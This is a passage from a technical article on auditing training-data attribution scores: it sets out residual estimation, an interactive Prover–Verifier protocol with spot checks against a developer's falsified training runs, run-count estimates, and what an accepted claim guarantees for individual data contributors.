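2. Fit a quadratic to the estimates at 0, ρ and 2ρ. Its constant is the estimate of B₀ and its linear coefficient is the estimate of B₁. The fit allows no negative coefficients, since weights are sums of squares.
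3. Subtract both from the estimate of h(1).

For the three-source example with ρ = 0.1, the exact values are as follows.

| ρ | Average share of sources with the same status in both subsets | h(ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.0454 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.0816 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.40 |

The quadratic through the three upper points has the slope

B₁ = [4h(0.1) − h(0.2) − 3h(0)] / 0.2 = (0.1816 − 0.0816 − 0.03) / 0.2 = 0.35

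at zero. The residual is therefore 0.40 − 0.01 − 0.35 = 0.04, as it should be. At no point did the calculation use the scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

The answer is exact here because no more than two sources interact, so h is a quadratic. When larger groups interact, the fit is slightly off. The four-source example, where a model needs source 1 or 2 and also source 3 or 4, has interactions among three and four sources, and its true residual is 0.1055. With exact values of h, the algorithm gives 0.1058 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.116 at ρ = 0.5. Both estimates are too high, which makes the auditor slightly too lenient.

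### How many training runs it takes

A smaller ρ reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier. In the three-source example, h(0) and h(0.1) differ by only 0.035, and the auditor must estimate that difference by averaging products that vary by about 0.4 from pair to pair. The calculation then divides by 2ρ, which magnifies errors. At ρ = 0.1, an error in h(ρ) produces an error 20 times as large in B₁.

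With n runs, the sampling error in h is roughly 1/√n, so the sampling error in the slope is roughly 1/(ρ√n). The bias of the quadratic fit is roughly ρ². To keep the bias near ε, the auditor chooses ρ near √ε. The sampling error in the slope is then about 1/√(εn), which falls to ε when n is about 1/ε³. A straight line through the values at 0 and ρ would be simpler, but its bias is roughly ρ, so the auditor would need ρ near ε and about 1/ε⁴ runs.

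None of these expressions contains N, for the same reason as in the simple check of the prediction error. Ordinary regression, by contrast, needs over 50,000 runs just to determine 50,000 scores. The penalty that Ilyas and colleagues use can reduce this number a lot. A penalised fit to 10,000 CIFAR-10 models predicted better than an unpenalised fit to 300,000.

However, 1/ε³ leaves out a large constant factor. At ε = 0.05 it equals 8,000, but estimating the residual in the three-source example to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 200,000 training runs if the auditor sets ρ to √0.05 (about 0.22) and uses equal numbers of pairs at 0, ρ and 2ρ. Subtracting the average output from f beforehand makes h(0) zero and saves about two thirds of the runs. For a dataset of 50,000 examples, that is still more runs than the number of scores regression has to determine, so the advantage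 over learning the scores appears only with larger datasets.

If each run has its own seed, the seed variance raises the average of f(x)² and therefore the estimated residual. It raises the measured prediction error by the same amount, so it cancels out when the auditor subtracts one from the other. But it also makes the products much noisier. For the median CIFAR-10 question, Vary and colleagues report a seed variance 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of subset, so the auditor would need about twenty times as many runs for the same precision.

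### An alternative with independent subsets

*Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2018) studies the same problem for data in general. It estimates how well the best linear predictor could do when there is too little data to find it. The estimator works with independent samples, which here are independent random subsets. For p = 1/2, the auditor multiplies the outputs of two trained models, then multiplies the result by the number of examples on which their subsets agree minus the number on which they disagree. On average, this gives exactly B₁. After removing the average from f, the auditor averages this product over all pairs of models and subtracts the result from the average squared output.

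The number of samples needed grows with the square root of the number of scores. Kong and Valiant explain that this can be far fewer than learning the scores would take, because the auditor needs only the sum of their squares. Each score is too noisy to use, but much of the noise averages out in the sum. In simulations with up to 50,000 variables, the estimator recovered the unexplained share of the variance from fewer samples than variables. A known lower bound shows that no method restricted to independent samples can improve on the square root. To remove the dependence on the number of scores altogether, the auditor has to choose how the subsets overlap, as Saunshi and colleagues do.

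For many datasets, though, Kong and Valiant's estimator needs fewer runs than the noise-stability method, despite growing with the square root of N. If we spread the weights of the three-source example over 50,000 training examples and ignore seed variance, the estimator needs about 5,000 runs for the accuracy that took the noise-stability method about 200,000. It needs fewer because it can pair every model with every other, so 5,000 runs provide 12.5 million pairs, while the noise-stability method uses each model in only one pair. At this accuracy, the noise-stability method needs fewer runs only when the dataset has more than about 80 million examples, or about 9 million if the auditor subtracts the average output for that method too. Karchmer and colleagues require that the auditor's work not grow with N, which rules out Kong and Valiant's estimator in principle, but an auditor with a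 small image classifier has no reason to impose that requirement.

### How linear real models are

Saunshi and colleagues tried their algorithm on 1,000 test examples. They normalised the residual to measure the size of the interactions relative to the whole output. The normalised residual was below 0.1 for almost half of the test examples. In the three-source example it is 0.1, which is the residual of 0.04 divided by the average squared output of 0.40. So separate scores capture most of the effect of the choice of training data for many outputs, but for more than half of the test examples the interactions are at least as important as in the three-source example.

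This looks worse than the correlation above 0.99 that Ilyas and colleagues report for their CIFAR-10 predictors, but that figure pools the predictions for 10,000 test images. Some images are easy for every model and others are hard for every model, so a predictor that gets only each image's average right will have a high pooled correlation. An auditor usually has to judge a claim about one output, so that output's residual is more relevant.

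The linear fit was worst for examples near the decision boundary, where the models rate the right class and a wrong one as almost equally likely. This is inconvenient for auditing because people are especially likely to dispute an output that could easily have gone the other way, such as a narrowly rejected loan application, and even the best scores have the largest errors for those outputs.

Saunshi and colleagues tested the algorithm by comparing its estimates at two values of ρ. The true residual does not depend on ρ, so perfect estimates would have a correlation of 1. The actual correlation was about 0.8. If the errors at the two values were independent and of similar size, about a fifth of the variation in the estimates between examples was error. The estimates are good enough to tell which outputs are roughly linear. But an auditor has to compare the residual of one output with a fixed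 tolerance, and a correlation cannot show whether the estimates are all too high or all too low.

### The check without interaction

With an estimate of the residual, an auditor can check a claim alone. Karchmer and colleagues set out this non-interactive check as a baseline for their protocol. The Prover sends the scores, and the Verifier does the rest:

1. Train about 1/ε² models on fresh random subsets and estimate the prediction error of the claimed scores.
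2. Train about 1/ε³ models on correlated pairs of subsets and estimate the residual.
3. Accept if the estimated error exceeds the estimated residual by no more than an allowance for sampling error.

An allowance of ε/2 works if both estimates are within ε/4 of the truth. The best possible scores then always pass, because the two estimates differ by at most ε/2. Scores with a gap above ε always fail, because the estimates differ by more than ε/2 even if both errors favour the Prover. Scores with a gap between zero and ε may pass or fail.

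In the three-source example, a Verifier with a tolerance of 0.05 and perfect estimates would accept any error up to 0.04 + 0.025 = 0.065. The best scores would therefore pass and the halved scores would fail, which no fixed threshold could ensure. However, the scores that assign zero to source 3 would still pass.

The Verifier must estimate the residual to within ε/4, which is 0.0125 for a tolerance of 0.05. The number of runs grows with the cube of the precision, so this fourfold improvement raises it from 200,000 to nearly 13 million. At 17 seconds each for the small CIFAR-10 networks, these runs would take about seven years on one A100. Kong and Valiant's estimator would need about 23,000 runs, or four and a half days, again without seed variance.

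The residual depends on the behaviour, the training recipe and p, but not on anyone's scores, so the Verifier does not have to estimate it again for every claim. If the developer and a supplier each submit a list of scores for the same output, the Verifier needs to estimate the residual only once and measure the prediction error for each list.

The Verifier doesn't have to train these models itself. The algorithm uses only their outputs, and Karchmer and colleagues prove that a few false outputs barely change the estimate. The Verifier can therefore leave the training to the Prover, which is best equipped to do it, provided the Verifier can detect when the Prover returns many false outputs.

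## The interactive protocol, step by step

When the Verifier checks a claim alone, most of its work goes into estimating the residual, which takes on the order of 1/ε³ training runs. In the protocol of Karchmer and colleagues, the Prover does these runs. The Verifier repeats a random sample of them to check the Prover's work, and tests the scores on subsets it chooses itself. Each of these two tasks takes on the order of 1/ε² runs.

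Goldwasser and colleagues call a simple version of this idea query delegation. The Prover labels a long list of examples, and the Verifier checks a few of the labels before running an ordinary learning algorithm on all the examples. A few wrong labels can always escape the check, so the learning algorithm has to tolerate them. In attribution, the examples are subsets of the training data, the labels are the models trained on those subsets, and the residual estimate has to tolerate a few incorrect models.

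### The two messages

Before the protocol starts, the parties agree on the training set, the inclusion probability p, the measured behaviour f and the training recipe, which includes the model architecture, loss function and stopping rule. They also agree on an equivalence check to decide whether two training runs count as having produced the same model.

1. The Verifier draws about 1/ε³ correlated pairs of random subsets for the residual estimate, with ρ near √ε. These are the challenge subsets. It chooses a random seed for each and picks about 1/ε² of them at random for spot checks.
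2. The Verifier draws another 1/ε² or so independent random subsets for testing the scores.
3. The Verifier sends the Prover the challenge subsets and their seeds, and keeps everything else to itself.
4. The Prover trains a model on every challenge subset with the given seed. It sends back all the trained models, together with its scores and the constant.
5. The Verifier repeats the training runs it picked for spot checks. If any result fails the equivalence check, it rejects the claim.
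6. The Verifier measures f on the returned models and estimates the residual from the results.
7. The Verifier trains models on its undisclosed test subsets and estimates the prediction error of the scores.
8. The Verifier accepts if the estimated error is at most the estimated residual plus ε/2.

Only steps 3 and 4 involve a message. The last step is the same as in the non-interactive check and works if both estimates are within ε/4 of the truth.

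A rejection at step 5 means the Prover returned at least one model that the recipe and seed do not produce. A rejection at step 8 means only that the scores seem too far from the best ones, which can also happen to an honest claimant.

The seeds in step 3 let the Verifier repeat a run. In step 7 the Verifier uses fresh seeds, so seed noise cancels out of the comparison on average, as it does when the Verifier works alone.

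### What the Prover must not know

If the Prover knew which runs the Verifier was going to repeat, it could carry out those runs honestly and make up the rest. The Verifier can avoid leaking its choice by waiting until it has received the models before picking the runs to check.

The test subsets must stay secret because, as in the simple check, a Prover who knew them could fit its scores to them. The Verifier cannot use the challenge subsets for this test, since the Prover sees them before it sends its scores. In Karchmer and colleagues' short summary of the protocol, the Verifier estimates the error from the returned models, which would permit this attack. Their full algorithm instead uses undisclosed subsets, and the proof depends on them.

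The Prover can easily tell which challenge subsets form a pair. With 50,000 examples, p = 1/2 and ρ = 0.3, the two subsets of a pair agree on about 65 per cent of the examples, while unrelated subsets agree on 50 per cent, to within a fraction of a percentage point. The Verifier does not need to hide the pairing, because the proof allows for a Prover that falsifies whichever runs help it most.

### Why a dishonest Prover fails

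Suppose the Prover submits scores with a gap above ε. It cannot influence the estimated error, because the Verifier itself trains the models used for that estimate. It can cheat only by returning false models that make the estimated residual too large. Let m be the number of false models among n challenge runs, and let k be the number of spot checks.

If m is large, the spot checks will probably find a false model. The chance that all k checks miss is at most

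(1 − m/n)ᵏ ≤ exp(−km/n).

For example, if 60 of 6,000 models are false, the probability that 300 spot checks miss all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Since k is about 1/ε² and n is about 1/ε³, the exponent km/n is about εm. The checks will therefore almost certainly catch a Prover who returns many more than 1/ε false models.

If m is small, all the spot checks may pass, but the false models barely change the residual estimate. Leaving aside the rule against negative coefficients, that estimate is

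h(1) − h(0) − [4h(ρ) − h(2ρ) − 3h(0)] / (2ρ),

where each h is an average of products of two outputs. If f always lies between −b and b, each product lies between −b² and b². One false model changes one product by at most 2b², so m false models change an average over n products by at most

2b²m/n.

With m around 1/ε and n around 1/ε³, this is on the order of b²ε². Dividing by ρ, which is about √ε, raises it to the order of b²ε^1.5. The sampling error of the averages is about 1/√n, or ε^1.5, which becomes ε after the same division. For small ε, the false models therefore shift the estimate by less than sampling error does, and large enough samples keep the total error below ε/4.

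Three things can go wrong for the Verifier. The spot checks can miss a large number of false models, the residual estimate can be off by more than ε/4, and so can the error estimate. The proof shows that each happens with probability at most δ/4, so the Verifier accepts bad scores with probability at most 3δ/4. This holds even if the Prover has unlimited computing power, because more computation does not help it guess the Verifier's random choices.

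### Counting the training runs

According to the theorem, the Verifier does on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² training runs. (One version of the abstract has 1/ε, but the theorem, its proof and the abstract published by NeurIPS all have 1/ε².) Karchmer and colleagues do not specify the constants, so the following table sets them all to one. It uses natural logarithms and δ = 0.05, and is meant only to illustrate how the numbers grow.

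| ε | Spot checks | Test runs | Verifier's total | Prover's challenge runs (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 300 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 0.05 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 48,000 |
| 0.01 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 6 million |

The small CIFAR-10 networks of Ilyas and colleagues take 17 seconds each to train on one A100. With that hardware, the Verifier would need about three hours at ε = 0.1 and twelve days at ε = 0.01. The Prover would need 6,000 runs at ε = 0.1, which would take 28 hours on one A100. At ε = 0.01 it would need 6 million runs, nearly twice the 3.15 million models that Ilyas and colleagues trained for their whole CIFAR-10 study. Those runs would take about 150 days on a machine with eight A100s, which trains around 40,000 such models a day.

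The Prover trains about 1/ε times as many models as the Verifier, so delegation saves the most when the tolerance ε is small. But a Verifier who can train 60,000 models hardly needs help with a dataset of 50,000 examples, because it could fit the scores itself. The protocol becomes more useful as the dataset grows, because the numbers in the table don't depend on the dataset's size.

An honest Prover may not need to train a separate set of models to compute its scores. Each challenge subset, taken alone, is an ordinary random subset, so the Prover can use the models trained on these subsets as data for its regression. This does not weaken the check, because the Verifier tests the scores on other subsets.

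### How large the constants are

In practice the constants are much larger than one. To estimate the error to within ε/4 with a failure probability of δ/4, Hoeffding's inequality requires

8 ln(8/δ)/ε²

test runs if the squared differences lie between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 that is about 4,060 runs, compared with 300 in the table.

The number of spot checks grows even more because the slope calculation magnifies the effect of false models. In the three-source example with ρ = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the halved scores have an error of 0.1275, so a developer who submits them has to raise the residual estimate from 0.04 to 0.1025. An error in h(0.1) changes the residual estimate by 20 times as much, so lowering h(0.1) by about 0.003 is enough.

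In some pairs, both subsets contain all three sources, so both models have a margin of 1.2 and the product is 1.44. If the developer replaces one of them with a false model whose margin is −1.2, the product becomes −1.44. Doing this in one out of every 920 pairs at ρ = 0.1 lowers h(0.1) by the required amount. Only one in 1,840 of the models at this ρ is false, so the Verifier would have to repeat about 5,500 of their training runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Even if the Verifier used all 1,200 spot checks in the table on this group, the developer would escape detection more than half the time. A careful Verifier might notice that a model trained on all the data has a strangely low margin, but the proof doesn't rely on this.

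The full guarantee requires even more spot checks, because the Verifier must also reject scores with gaps just above 0.05. If it allows false models to shift the residual estimate by at most ε/8, a tenth of the shift in this example, it needs ten times as many spot checks, or about 55,000. At this accuracy, the Prover would have to do nearly 13 million runs. If the example's weights are spread over 50,000 training examples, Kong and Valiant's estimator needs about 23,000 runs and no Prover. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, an auditor who can train that many models is therefore better off estimating the residual without a Prover. Their estimator needs more runs as the dataset grows, and on these assumptions the interactive protocol takes fewer runs for the Verifier once the dataset reaches a few hundred thousand examples.

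### Sending the scores first

The Verifier could save many runs if the Prover had to send its scores before seeing any subsets. This follows from a result in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) on the simpler problem of how an auditor can check a claimed average, such as the share of a model's answers that are harmful. Let g be the difference between the largest discrepancy the auditor must accept and the smallest it must reject. The Prover evaluates about 1/g² random cases, and the auditor repeats only about 1/g of them. To shift the average by g, the Prover must falsify at least a share g of the results, so a sample of a few times 1/g will probably include a false one. Couteau and colleagues also prove these numbers are the best possible, up to constant factors.

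The prediction error of a list of scores is an average of this kind. Once the Prover has committed to its scores, the Verifier can safely reveal the test subsets, let the Prover train those models too, and repeat about 1/ε of the runs itself.

The residual estimate also needs fewer spot checks than the theorem calls for. The proof allows only 1/ε false models, but by the bounds above, about 1/ε^1.5 would shift the estimate by only about ε, which is no more than the sampling error. If the Verifier only has to catch a Prover who returns more than 1/ε^1.5 false models, about 1/ε^1.5 spot checks are enough.

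Together, these changes reduce the Verifier's work from the order of 1/ε² to 1/ε^1.5. With all constants set to one, the Verifier would train about 3,300 models at ε = 0.01 instead of 60,000. This variant requires a third message and about 30,000 more runs by the Prover, a small addition to its 6 million. Karchmer and colleagues use only two messages, so their theorem does not cover this variant. The real constants would also be much larger than one.

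### Many outputs and many auditors

When a dispute concerns many outputs, such as a thousand generated songs, the Prover sends a separate list of scores for each. Karchmer and colleagues extend the protocol to this case by dividing δ among the outputs, as in the simple check. For a thousand outputs at ε = 0.1, again with constants of one, the Verifier's total rises from 600 runs to about 2,000, and the Prover's from 6,000 to about 20,000.

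An interactive proof convinces only the Verifier who takes part, as Ngo and Kim (2026) point out in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*. Each new Verifier sends its own challenges, so the company would have to repeat expensive computations for each one, and it may refuse. If it cooperates only once, everyone else has to trust that one Verifier. This is a problem in a royalty scheme with thousands of suppliers, who may not agree on whom to trust.

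The parties can avoid repeating the Prover's work by taking the challenges from a public source of randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version of query delegation in which both sides read the same random string, so the Prover can publish a single message for anyone to check later. Couteau and colleagues suggest using a lottery draw held after the model is fixed. The model's owner evaluates the resulting test cases once, and any number of auditors can spot-check the results.

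The same arrangement would work for attribution. After the developer fixes the training set, the recipe and the outputs in question, a lottery draw determines the challenge subsets and seeds. The developer trains the models and publishes them with its scores. Each auditor then picks its own spot checks and test subsets. The developer has already published its scores, so it cannot adapt them to these choices.

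Ngo and Kim propose certificates that need no interaction. They consider algorithms that use data only through queries for averages, where each query can depend on earlier answers. The learner publishes its result with all the answers, and users check the answers on their own data. For k queries, the number of samples needed grows with log k for checking and with √k for the best learning methods.

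Attribution scores are also averages over random subsets, but publishing and checking them in the same way would be no more efficient than computing them. An auditor could check all N scores to within a margin τ using about log(N)/τ² training runs. But the gap is a sum of N squared errors, so keeping it below ε would require a τ of about √(ε/N), and therefore about N log(N)/ε runs.

### Honest claimants with approximate scores

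The completeness proof assumes that the honest Prover submits the best possible scores. Whether a real claimant's estimates pass depends on how the claimant computed them.

Suppose we again spread the weights of the three-source example over 50,000 training examples, and a claimant trains 300,000 models on random halves of the data. If it computes empirical influences, by comparing the average output with and without each example, each score has a variance of about 0.39/300,000. Over 50,000 scores this adds up to a gap of about 0.065, so a Verifier with a tolerance of 0.05 should reject the claim. If the claimant uses the same models for an ordinary regression, the gap is only about 0.008 and the claim will normally pass. Regression does better because it accounts for all the examples at once, which leaves only the interactions as noise. (Both figures ignore seed noise.)

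Penalised regression, which Ilyas and colleagues use, leaves a gap that more training runs don't remove if the penalty stays the same. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* shows that, at a given p, the penalty moves every score towards zero by the same amount and sets the smallest scores to exactly zero. If it lowered scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 by 0.05 each, the gap would be 0.0075, well within the tolerance, but source 3 would lose half its score. A claimant could refit the nonzero scores without a penalty before sending them.

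The parties can also change the acceptance rule so that the Verifier reliably accepts approximate scores. If the Verifier must accept every gap up to some value g₀ and still reject every gap above ε, it can accept when the estimated error exceeds the estimated residual by at most (ε + g₀)/2, provided each estimate is within (ε − g₀)/4 of its true value. With g₀ = ε/2, the estimates must be twice as accurate as before, which takes about four times as many test runs and eight times as many challenge runs.

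A rejected claimant may want to improve its scores and try again, but every attempt gives a dishonest claimant another chance to pass. At δ = 0.05, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts could be about 40 per cent. The parties can agree on a maximum of ten attempts and lower δ to 0.005, which raises the number of runs by about 77 per cent. The Verifier should draw new test subsets for each attempt, because the claimant learns something about the old ones from each rejection.

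### Attribution to parts of a model

Karchmer and colleagues note that their results apply to any linear predictor of this form, whatever the entries of x stand for. Another use is component attribution, which estimates how much each part of a finished model contributes to an output.

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) switch off random groups of components by setting their weights to zero, and record the output on a given example. They then use regression to fit one score per component. The components can be the filters of an image classifier or single rows of its weight matrices. The smallest of their three main tests had 2,306 components and used 50,000 evaluations, and the largest had 82,944 components and used 200,000.

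Here each evaluation of f requires only one run of the finished model on the input, with no training. For a small classifier, the Verifier could evaluate f tens of thousands of times in a reasonable time, so it may not need a Prover. Delegation helps more if the model is large or the parties want a very small tolerance. The Verifier can also compare results more easily because there is no training randomness.

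Shah and colleagues switch off 5 or 10 per cent of the components at a time, which corresponds to an inclusion probability of 0.95 or 0.9 in the notation for training data. The gap formula multiplies the squared errors in the scores by 0.19 or 0.36, so the Verifier needs a smaller tolerance to detect the same errors. They also switch off a fixed number each time, whereas the protocol requires an independent random choice for each component.

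Component scores describe how the finished model computes its answer, not which examples it learned from, so they don't settle a dispute between data suppliers. Shah and colleagues also caution that setting a component's weights to zero is not the same as removing it, because the rest of the model then receives unusual inputs.

### What the Verifier needs

The protocol reduces the number of training runs, but the Verifier still needs the full training set, the complete recipe, and enough computing power for each run. It needs the full set because it can't predict which examples its random subsets will contain. This usually rules out a single data supplier, who has no right to see its competitors' data. An independent auditor could serve as Verifier under a confidentiality agreement, but would have to confirm that the training set and recipe were used to train the deployed model, since the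 protocol doesn't check this.

The Verifier must also receive and store the returned models. A model with 10 million parameters takes about 40 megabytes, so 6,000 of them take 240 gigabytes and 6 million take 240 terabytes. The residual estimate uses only the models' outputs, but the full models let the Verifier compare training runs more closely and measure other behaviours later. The challenge subsets are smaller, at about 6 kilobytes each for 50,000 examples. Instead of sending them all, the Verifier can send a short random key from which the Prover generates them. The Verifier must then generate its test subsets from a different key.

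Karchmer and colleagues report no experiments with the protocol. The closest test, in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, covers only the residual estimate, without a Prover who might cheat. It used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 600 pairs of subsets at each of three values of ρ. With ten seeds per subset, that came to 36,000 models at about 30 seconds each, or twelve and a half days on one graphics processor. The estimates were more stable when the fit also included the value at ρ = 1. A Verifier might want to include that value too, but Karchmer and colleagues' proof that a few false models do little harm covers only the fit without it.

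## What an accepted claim proves about a single contributor

When the Verifier accepts a list of scores, it knows that the gap is very probably at most ε, but a supplier who disputes an invoice wants to know whether its own score is right. Karchmer and colleagues motivate their protocol with a dispute of this kind, in which a user wants accurate scores overall but also wants to be sure that another user whose true score is lower doesn't receive a higher one. The protocol does not guarantee that the two users' scores will be in the right order.

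At p = 1/2, the gap is the sum of the squared errors in the scores. If the gap is at most ε, no single score can be off by more than √ε, which is 0.1 for ε = 0.01. In the three-source example, this limit is useful to source 1, whose score is 0.5. Source 3's score is only 0.1, so an error within the limit could still reduce it to 0.

### Fifty thousand equal contributors

The limit is much weaker when the credit is spread thinly. Let 50,000 contributors have equal scores whose squares add up to 0.5. Each squared score is then 0.00001, and each score is about 0.003. With a tolerance of 0.01, the guarantee does not exclude any of the following:

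- The developer sets the scores of 1,000 contributors to zero.
- It raises one contributor's score by 0.1, to about 33 times the correct value.
- It raises the scores of 5,000 favoured contributors by 45 per cent, which increases their share of a fixed pool from 10 to nearly 14 per cent.
- It cuts every score by 14 per cent and saves that much on a fixed rate per unit of score.

Each of these produces a gap of about 0.01. The Verifier accepts an excess of at most ε/2, so a developer who did one of these would usually fail. A developer who set somewhat fewer than 500 scores to zero would pass more often than not. The protocol reliably catches a developer who halves every score, the fraud that showed a simple error threshold was inadequate, because it produces a gap of 0.125.

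An accepted claim also proves little about how contributors rank. The accepted scores are guaranteed to rank two contributors correctly only if their true scores differ by more than √(2ε), which is 0.14 here, or about 45 times the average score. If one contributor's true score is twice another's, giving both the same score adds only 0.000005 to the gap.

An honest claimant's estimation errors can produce the same gap. If the errors are spread evenly, a gap of 0.01 means a typical score is off by 14 per cent, which most suppliers could probably accept. The Verifier measures only the total gap, so it can't distinguish a list with evenly spread errors from one in which 1,000 scores are wrongly zero and the rest are exact.

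### When checking takes less work than computing

A smaller tolerance would protect individual contributors better, but the check would take more computation. The following calculation estimates how far the tolerance can be reduced by comparing the Verifier's work with the work of computing all the scores. It sets all constants to one, including the factor log(1/δ).

If a claimant computes the scores by simple averaging over M training runs and f is typically about 1 in size, each score has a variance of about 1/M. The expected gap is then about N/M, so reducing it to ε takes about N/ε runs. The Verifier in the interactive protocol needs about 1/ε² runs, so verification saves work only if N is larger than 1/ε.

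The squared scores add up to at most the average of f(x)², which is about 1, so the average squared score is at most about 1/N. To protect an average contributor, the Verifier has to rule out that the developer set such a score to zero, which requires a tolerance ε below 1/N. But then 1/ε is larger than N, and verifying takes more runs than computing the scores. The table shows this for the 50,000 equal contributors.

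| ε | Verifier's runs | Runs to compute all scores | Scores that could be zero | Possible inflation of one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 101-fold |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 5 million | 1,000 | 33-fold |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 50 million | 100 | 11-fold |
| 0.00001 | 10 billion | 5 billion | 1 | 2-fold |

The Verifier saves less when scores are computed with a better method. Ordinary regression takes about N(1 + R/ε) runs, where R is the residual. With a residual of 0.04 and a tolerance of 0.01, that is 250,000 runs instead of 5 million. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* reports that if only S of the examples matter, penalised regression needs about S log(N)/ε² runs, so the Verifier saves at most a factor of about S log(N). The paper's worst case for ordinary regression is N/ε² runs. Simple averaging needs fewer, so comparing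 the protocol with that worst case would misleadingly suggest a saving at every tolerance.

Checking each score separately to within 0.1 would take an average over about 1,100 runs, while the Verifier uses 10,000 at ε = 0.01. But a developer could pass the separate checks by setting all 50,000 scores to zero, which the protocol's joint limit rules out.

### Scoring fewer, larger sources

One remedy is to score whole sources instead of single items. If 20 equal sources share the same total of 0.5, each has a score of about 0.16. A tolerance of 0.01 then prevents the developer from setting one score to zero, which would produce a gap of 0.025, but a source could still lose 63 per cent of its score. With 258 equal sources, the developer could set five scores to zero or raise one to 3.3 times its correct value. Using fewer sources also reduces the number of runs that verification saves. Computing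 the scores takes about 25,800 runs for 258 sources and 2,000 for 20, while the Verifier needs 10,000 in both cases. For the 20 sources, the auditor should therefore compute the scores itself.

*An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scored contributors in this way for three image generators. The contributors were 20 image classes (each standing for one labeller), 50 celebrities whose photographs were in the training data, and 258 Post-Impressionist artists. The measured behaviours were properties of the whole output, such as the diversity of the faces or the aesthetic quality of the best pictures.

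The results show that a developer can't score every item and add up the scores for each supplier. Doing this with TRAK, a widely used gradient-based method, gave linear datamodeling scores of 0.08, 0.03 and −0.08, while Shapley values estimated by retraining on sets of contributors reached 0.61, 0.26 and 0.61. Leave-one-out effects scored 0.31 with 20 contributors but close to zero with 50 and 258.

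To make this faster, Lin and colleagues removed many of the model's weights and briefly fine-tuned the smaller model on each subset. For the artists, this took 10.5 minutes per subset, about a nineteenth of the time for full retraining. An auditor could use the same shortcut, but the claim would then be about the fine-tuned models. Those models start from weights trained on every contributor's data, so leaving a contributor out of the fine-tuning does not fully remove its influence.

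Suppliers may also object to the grouping. A photographer whose pictures reach the developer through an agency still has to trust the agency to divide the money. The developer has to know which accounts belong together, but a supplier can register under false names.

### Testing one contributor's score

A contributor that cares only about its own score can have it tested directly. The auditor draws a random subset of everyone else's data and trains two models on it, one with the contributor's data and one without. The average difference between the two models' outputs over many pairs is twice the contributor's score. Since both models in a pair share the rest of their data, most of the variation due to that data cancels out.

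In the three-source example, the two outputs for source 3 always differ by 0.2. The auditor would therefore need only one pair to catch the developer who set this score to zero, a fraud that passes the full protocol at a tolerance of 0.05. For source 1, the difference is 1.4 or 0.6, depending on whether source 2 is in the subset, so the auditor needs several pairs.

With real models, the main obstacle is randomness in training. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 400 models trained on random subsets of the data rather than just two models that differ in one example, because with only two, the noise would drown out the example's effect. The rankings of examples were already nearly stable across separate sets of 96 models.

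If the output varies between seeds with variance v, and interactions are negligible, it takes about 2v/a² pairs for a score a to differ from zero by two standard errors. For one of the 50,000 contributors, a² is 0.00001. With a seed variance of 0.01, the test takes 2,000 pairs. With the noise that Vary and colleagues found for the median CIFAR-10 question, it takes about 340,000. Testing one of the 20 large sources would take about 140 pairs at the same noise level. Because the average squared score is at most about 1/N, the number of pairs needed to test an average contributor grows at least in proportion to the number of contributors, N.

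A contributor's payment from a fixed pool depends on everyone else's scores as well as its own, so even a precise test of one score doesn't determine the payment. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes data providers as outsiders who want to know the relative importance or rank of their data within the full training set. An accepted claim limits the error in the sum of all the scores to √(Nε), which is 14 per cent of the sum for the 50,000 contributors at a tolerance of 0.01. A contributor that knows its own score from a paired test can therefore work out its share of the pool to within roughly the same margin.

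### Average effects and the deployed model

So far, the correct score has meant the one that best predicts f on random subsets, but the developer trained the deployed model on all of the data. In the three-source example, removing source 1 lowers the margin by 1.0 on average over random subsets. Removing it from the full set lowers the margin by 1.4. Even a Verifier who confirmed the score of 0.5 with no error would therefore confirm only the average effect.

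The reason is that the effect of source 1 is 1.0 + 0.4x₂. In general, an example's effect is twice its score plus a term for each interaction that involves it. These terms average to zero over random subsets, but on the full set they can all have the same sign.

If the residual is small, the interactions must be weak on typical random subsets. At p = 1/2, the standard deviation of an example's effect is at most twice the square root of the residual, which is 0.4 for a residual of 0.04. But the full set is far larger than a typical subset. Random halves of 50,000 examples nearly always contain between 24,600 and 25,400, so an auditor who trains only on such subsets never sees how the model behaves when trained on nearly all 50,000.

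Ilyas and colleagues tested how well average scores predict the effect of removing images from the full training set. They removed between 10 and 1,280 images chosen in five ways, for example the images closest to the test image or those with the highest scores. They retrained and compared the change in margin with the sum of the removed images' scores. The correlation was 0.96 for CIFAR-10, with scores fitted on random halves of the training set, and 0.90 for FMoW, a set of satellite images, with scores fitted on random three-quarters. This is good evidence that average scores often predict the effects of removals from the full set, at least for groups of ten or more. It provides little evidence about single images, whose effects are smaller and harder to measure. Scores fitted at other inclusion probabilities also correlated strongly with the real changes, but each probability worked better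 for some kinds of removal than for others.

The parties could choose p close to 1 so that the random subsets resemble the full set, but wrong scores would then be harder to detect. Protecting the scores as well at p = 0.99 as at p = 1/2 requires a tolerance 25 times smaller, so by the 1/ε² rule the Verifier needs about 640 times as many runs. Outputs vary less between such similar subsets, which could offset part of this increase, but seed noise does not shrink.

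Some newer methods directly estimate the effect on the deployed model. *MAGIC* (2025) estimates how one specific model would have behaved with different training data, keeping its starting weights and other random choices fixed. It differentiates through the entire training run to calculate how the final output responds to a small change in how much each example counts in training. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the resulting scores form a linear approximation around the full dataset, and computing them for one output takes about as much compute as training.

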